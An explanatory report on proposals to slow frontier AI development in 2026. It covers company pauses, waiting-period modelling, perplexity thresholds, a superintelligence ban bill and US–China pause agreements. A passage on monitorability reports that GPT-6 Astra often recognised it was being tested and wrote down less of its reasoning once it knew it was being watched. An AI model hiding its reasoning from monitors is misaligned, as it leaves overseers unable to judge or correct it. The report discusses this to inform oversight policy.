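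In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 14-day wait delays ASI by about 37 days, presumably because the wait applies again to each new generation. Amodei had hoped for more in September, when he said that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". The forecast is speculative. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because the best AI model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

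Verification is again the weak point. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training begins. The 14-day rule also depends on Anthropic's own distinction between safety research and capability research. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check both the dates and the distinction, but Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

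### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic had already said in the risk section of its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported the delay at the time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported it again on the day the shares began trading.

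Tech Trenches concludes that this was the same delay Amodei announced a month later, and it probably was. Six weeks is more than a month, both delays concern pretraining of a new frontier model, and a company planning to start in November could well have decided by late October to wait. But the prospectus cited only the protection of weights, while Amodei also cited alignment. Anthropic might have postponed the same model twice or extended a shorter delay. The January date and the 14-day wait seem to have been new.

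If the delay was not news, the announcement was partly publicity. The earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal claims for a false statement in a prospectus. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

The blog suspects a commercial motive, since Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coinciding with product launches or fundraising. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. Several other things could explain the rise:

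- The price had been volatile. It had fallen below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold the shares only the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.
- MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares.
- In early trading, when investors had just read the essay, the shares were up only about 8%.

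The rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down, at least when the delay is six weeks and products already on sale are unaffected. Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The rise can't show why Amodei made the announcement.

### New models during the pauses

Competitors did not stop when one company did. Each pause in 2026 coincided with new models from other developers or from the same one.

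| Restraint in 2026 | Length | New models around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Grok 4.6 from xAI (12 August) |
| Anthropic pauses its riskiest training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access (30 September) |
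| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January at the earliest | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |

These launches show that one company's pause did not hold back the products available to customers. On 7 September the best score on an index of model performance from the research company Artificial Analysis was 53, shared by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month Opus 5.5 had reached 58, and OpenAI had stopped its most advanced training for a third of that month. The launches do not show that rivals sped up to exploit a pause, because developers had trained the models earlier.

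No slowdown is visible in the data so far, but pauses this short would be almost impossible to detect. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by 14 to 15 points a year. An 11-day halt to all progress would have left it about 0.4 points lower, and Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's o1 differ by that much between two editions of its table. A complete six-week halt would leave the best score about 1.7 points lower. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the same halt would leave that length about a fifth shorter than it would have been.

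Anthropic's latest delay cannot have affected any released model yet, because without it the postponed training would still be under way or only just finished. The delay might lead to a later release of the next generation in 2027, but outsiders would need to know the original release date to measure the effect. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the fieldwork ended in October and the finding mainly reflects the previous year. The August pauses may have made a small difference, but they clearly did not cancel the acceleration.

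### The cost of stopping alone

In 2026, OpenAI paused twice in two months while its rivals continued, which contradicts the claim that no developer will do so. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the September pause as having a "real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in overstating this harm, but the rival model Opus 5.5 came out two days after the pause began, when OpenAI could not have known how long its repairs would take.

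Most of these pauses also served the company that made them. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has ordinary business reasons to stop and fix the fault, as a carmaker does when its production line turns out defective cars. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it, but protecting its weights from theft also protects its most valuable property. No company has given up months of progress purely to reduce a danger to everyone else, except possibly Anthropic when it decided to hold back Mythos.

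Longer pauses would be harder to afford. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. A company that delays one training run wastes much less than this, because it can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But if it stopped developing better models for a year, it might struggle to find enough customers to pay for the remaining computing capacity.

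Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in the prospectus that it will not limit the pace of frontier AI development by itself, beyond accepting evaluators. He thinks the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Such a plan is compatible with a six-week delay, but might not be with a slowdown that lasted until researchers understood how to control the resulting systems.

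People disagree about how long that would take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the leading American companies might manage much of that delay together, although even one year is at or beyond the lead of 6 to 12 months that he thinks they have over Chinese models. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. In that case, no American company or group of companies could slow down for long enough without China's cooperation.

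OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at different times and for different reasons. That day, both called for common rules that would also bind their rivals.

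## Proposals to make slowing compulsory

A law or treaty binding every leading developer would reduce the main disadvantage of slowing down, which is that competitors keep going. On 30 November Amodei outlined such a law for the United States, and OpenAI proposed common standards that would hold AI back at set levels of capability. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause together and inspect each other's data centres.

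| Design | Who decides | What triggers a limit | How others check | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A US government agency | A much more capable model, or a missed safety threshold | Audits, tests and evaluators inside each company | The government blocks the model, and victims can still sue |
| OpenAI's standards | Nobody named | A set level of capability, measured partly by perplexity | Tests, starting with whether people can monitor the model | Nothing specified |
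| Casar–Sanders bill | A new federal department | 10²⁵ operations of training compute for the pause, superintelligence for the ban | Inspections and approval before release | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |
| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | AI at the level of top human experts, in 2035 | Chip counts and audits of data centres | The other country can resume development |

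### A waiting period for new models

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises Amodei's five principles:

- Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine the model, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
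- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

Most product rules apply only when a company sells something. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends treating AI the same way, as new drugs are treated, with research at full speed and thorough tests before release. But companies also use unreleased models in their own research, so Amodei's proposed rules would cover internal use too.

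The waiting period is the most original of the five principles. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would apply to significantly more capable frontier models, and an authorised agency could extend it considerably.

Suppose a company uses each generation of models to help build the next, which takes 120 days, so it completes about 3.0 generations a year. If it must wait 75 days before using each new model, and does nothing in the meantime, each cycle takes 195 days and it completes 1.9 a year.

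That is an upper bound on the slowdown, because human researchers and older models keep working during the wait. If research goes 25% faster with the new model than with the old one, 75 days of work with the old model achieve what the new one would have done in 60. The remaining 60 days of work then bring the cycle to 135 days, or 2.7 generations a year. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the cycle takes about 158 days, or 2.3 generations a year. The continued work is also why Gould and Bostock expect a waiting period to delay superintelligence so little.

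A fixed wait holds a company back more as its research speeds up. If the company finished a new generation of models every 30 days, the newest model it could use for capability research would always be two or three generations old. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Companies might find ways around the wait. A company could train a series of slightly better models, none improved enough over the last to count as significantly more capable. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety research, but some safety methods also make models more capable, as the technique behind ChatGPT did.

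Evaluators inside the company would have to spot such evasions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to that of employees. The commentator thezvi complains that companies have not granted the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

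### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, alongside other tests.

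Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores being better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

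OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity has some advantages for a regulator, since a model can't reach a perfect score and make the test useless, as has happened with many benchmarks. It also falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so a developer can usually predict when a model will reach a given threshold.

But perplexity scores depend on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Companies would need to agree on both, and to keep the text secret so that no developer could train on it. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. The other tests would have to detect this.

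OpenAI wants the safety requirement for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it solves a problem. According to Business Today, Greg Brockman said this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

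80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. Safety testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding rule on monitorability might therefore have delayed OpenAI's own flagship.

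OpenAI does not say where the first threshold should be, who would judge the safeguards, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without them. It was more specific about enforcement three years earlier, when *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year and creating an international authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their use. The new proposal has a better measure of capability but does not include an authority to apply it.

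### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar want to ban companies from ever building superintelligent AI. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced in September is narrower, covering AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The change matters because a court might have found that existing models already met the first definition.

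The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, from 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would affect many models besides the most capable ones.

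If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then a year from now a training run just below the limit could achieve what takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today. The head of the department would therefore adjust the limit every year.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covered, or deploy any they had not yet released. Taken literally, this ban would also stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the president and Congress staffed the department. An administration that disliked the pause could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

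After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop or release advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some could be banned from the industry for 10 years. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

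The bill would not bind other countries, though it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

### How long a US–China agreement could last

In Plan A, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters.

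Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals could sustain such a pause. In his model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that had stopped.

If both countries stop but the follower might cheat, the leader has to detect a secret advance and respond before the follower catches up. The longer the follower would take to catch up, the less monitoring the leader needs to deter cheating. Each country accepts the agreement only if the burden of monitoring is no greater than its gain from cooperating.

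The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. After two years of pause, a secret programme would need only 5.74 months to catch the leader. Once this time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring becomes too expensive and voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

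| Conditions in Gan's example | Months of pause that cooperation can support |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need much more than either improvement alone. Growing compute shortens the time to respond, so the two governments could also limit the number of new chips, which would prevent an overhang too.

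An agreement is also harder to sustain when both sides have equal compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States may therefore find a pause easier to verify while it still has far more chips than China.

All these numbers depend on assumed values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, so they are not forecasts. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, but a government might care more about the secrets inspectors could learn, as the United States did when it rejected inspections for biological weapons. In his model, as in the assurance game, it is still a stable outcome for both countries to race.

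### When to lift the limits

Governments may hesitate to join a pause if they cannot see how it will end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, among others. None of them stated conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly had rules for countries that wanted to leave.

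Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the compute used in training, and compares several ways to relax the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But developers who expected the cap to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race, and the cap would end whether or not AI had become safe. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter, and some would refuse to join the agreement if the council could overrule them.

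He recommends combining the two. The cap would hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, set up at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development. Those conditions would then determine when to raise the cap.

A country could still leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders, the leaders would need to be free to respond before that country's data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. This notice period would also give the remaining members little warning if the country that left already had idle chips and data centres.

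### What binds developers now

None of the main rules in force at the end of 2026 limits how fast a company may improve its models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that Trump's executive order of June is also voluntary, inviting developers to share new models with the government before release.

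California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. These laws give outsiders more information, but a company that complies can still train its next model as soon as it likes. Published plans may also differ from the ones a company follows. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law but bases its real decisions on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

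The EU has the strongest binding powers over the models themselves. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Casar–Sanders bill. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers about as heavily as deployers, and to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company could leave that market and continue its research elsewhere.

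The United States and China announced in September that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks on advanced AI, but neither country has agreed to slow down. Amodei welcomes the channel, which would help each government find out about accidents.

### Bills and lawsuits before the new Congress

The Casar–Sanders bill was still in committee in both chambers in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Its chances have improved because Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban to be the Democrats' priority from "day 1". Some Republicans also want new rules, and in September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight.

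Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Supporters of a narrower rule, such as a waiting period, might try to attach it to a bill he wants to sign, as congressional leaders did with the chip controls.

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

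The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices, arguing that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they say they have diverted money from other work to deal with the threat, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. Their evidence includes the companies' own warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe.

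A judge would have to decide whether harm that has not yet happened justifies stopping an industry, and how to tell whether one model is more capable than another. An order would also leave every other developer free to continue.

State governments have made narrower requests. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued the company, partly to bar it from building self-improving AI unless it could ensure that the AI was aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida's request was still pending in November. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

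### Objections and replies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, suspects that the leading companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks they would use large teams of lawyers to "close the club behind them". It is fair to question the motives of companies that call for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for one in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares.

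But the proposals apply only to frontier developers, so a small company would face them only if it came close to overtaking the leaders. A waiting period also hurts the leader most, because it has the newest models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for careless harm even if they have followed the rules. These requests do not look like a bid for protection. The risk of capture is greater in OpenAI's design, where developers might set the thresholds themselves.

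Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure. Officials might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and either mistake would affect the whole industry. The long American ban on trials of strep A vaccines shows how much harm excessive caution can do. A fixed waiting period reduces the risk of such mistakes because officials do not have to judge each model. Letting officials extend the period brings the risk back, so a law could require them to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal.

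In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend starting now to prepare the means to slow down, and choosing policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Governments would still have to decide when to use those means.

The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei again relies on America's lead, which he wants Congress to protect with stricter chip controls. But Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period before the leader can use new models in research lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the danger worldwide. The wait slows the leader most in the last months, when AI is most capable, so the follower can catch up then. Minimum requirements for compute spread the delay more evenly. Slowing the follower's own research, or the spread of knowledge to it, gives the leader more time.

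However, those measures could make a treaty less likely. Observer reports that China already suspects that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up.

Antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree among themselves without government involvement. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as one. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would be delaying products to protect the public rather than to save money, but a court might not accept that as a defence.

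Each company can still decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did, or to publish its perplexity scores, as OpenAI has promised to do. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements, provided officials made sure companies did not use them to fix prices or divide up customers.

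Other critics find pacing too weak. Casar replied to Amodei's essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders had already argued that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. thezvi doubts that Amodei's tests and risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined.

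A 75-day wait, repeated with each generation, might delay the most dangerous systems by some months. That would help if more testing and better security could solve the remaining problems. If Lifland is right that solving them would take many years, only something like the ban or Plan A would allow enough time.

A ban would also be hard to enforce, because officials would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it. They would need many of the tools in Amodei's proposal, including evaluators inside the companies and the power to block a model.
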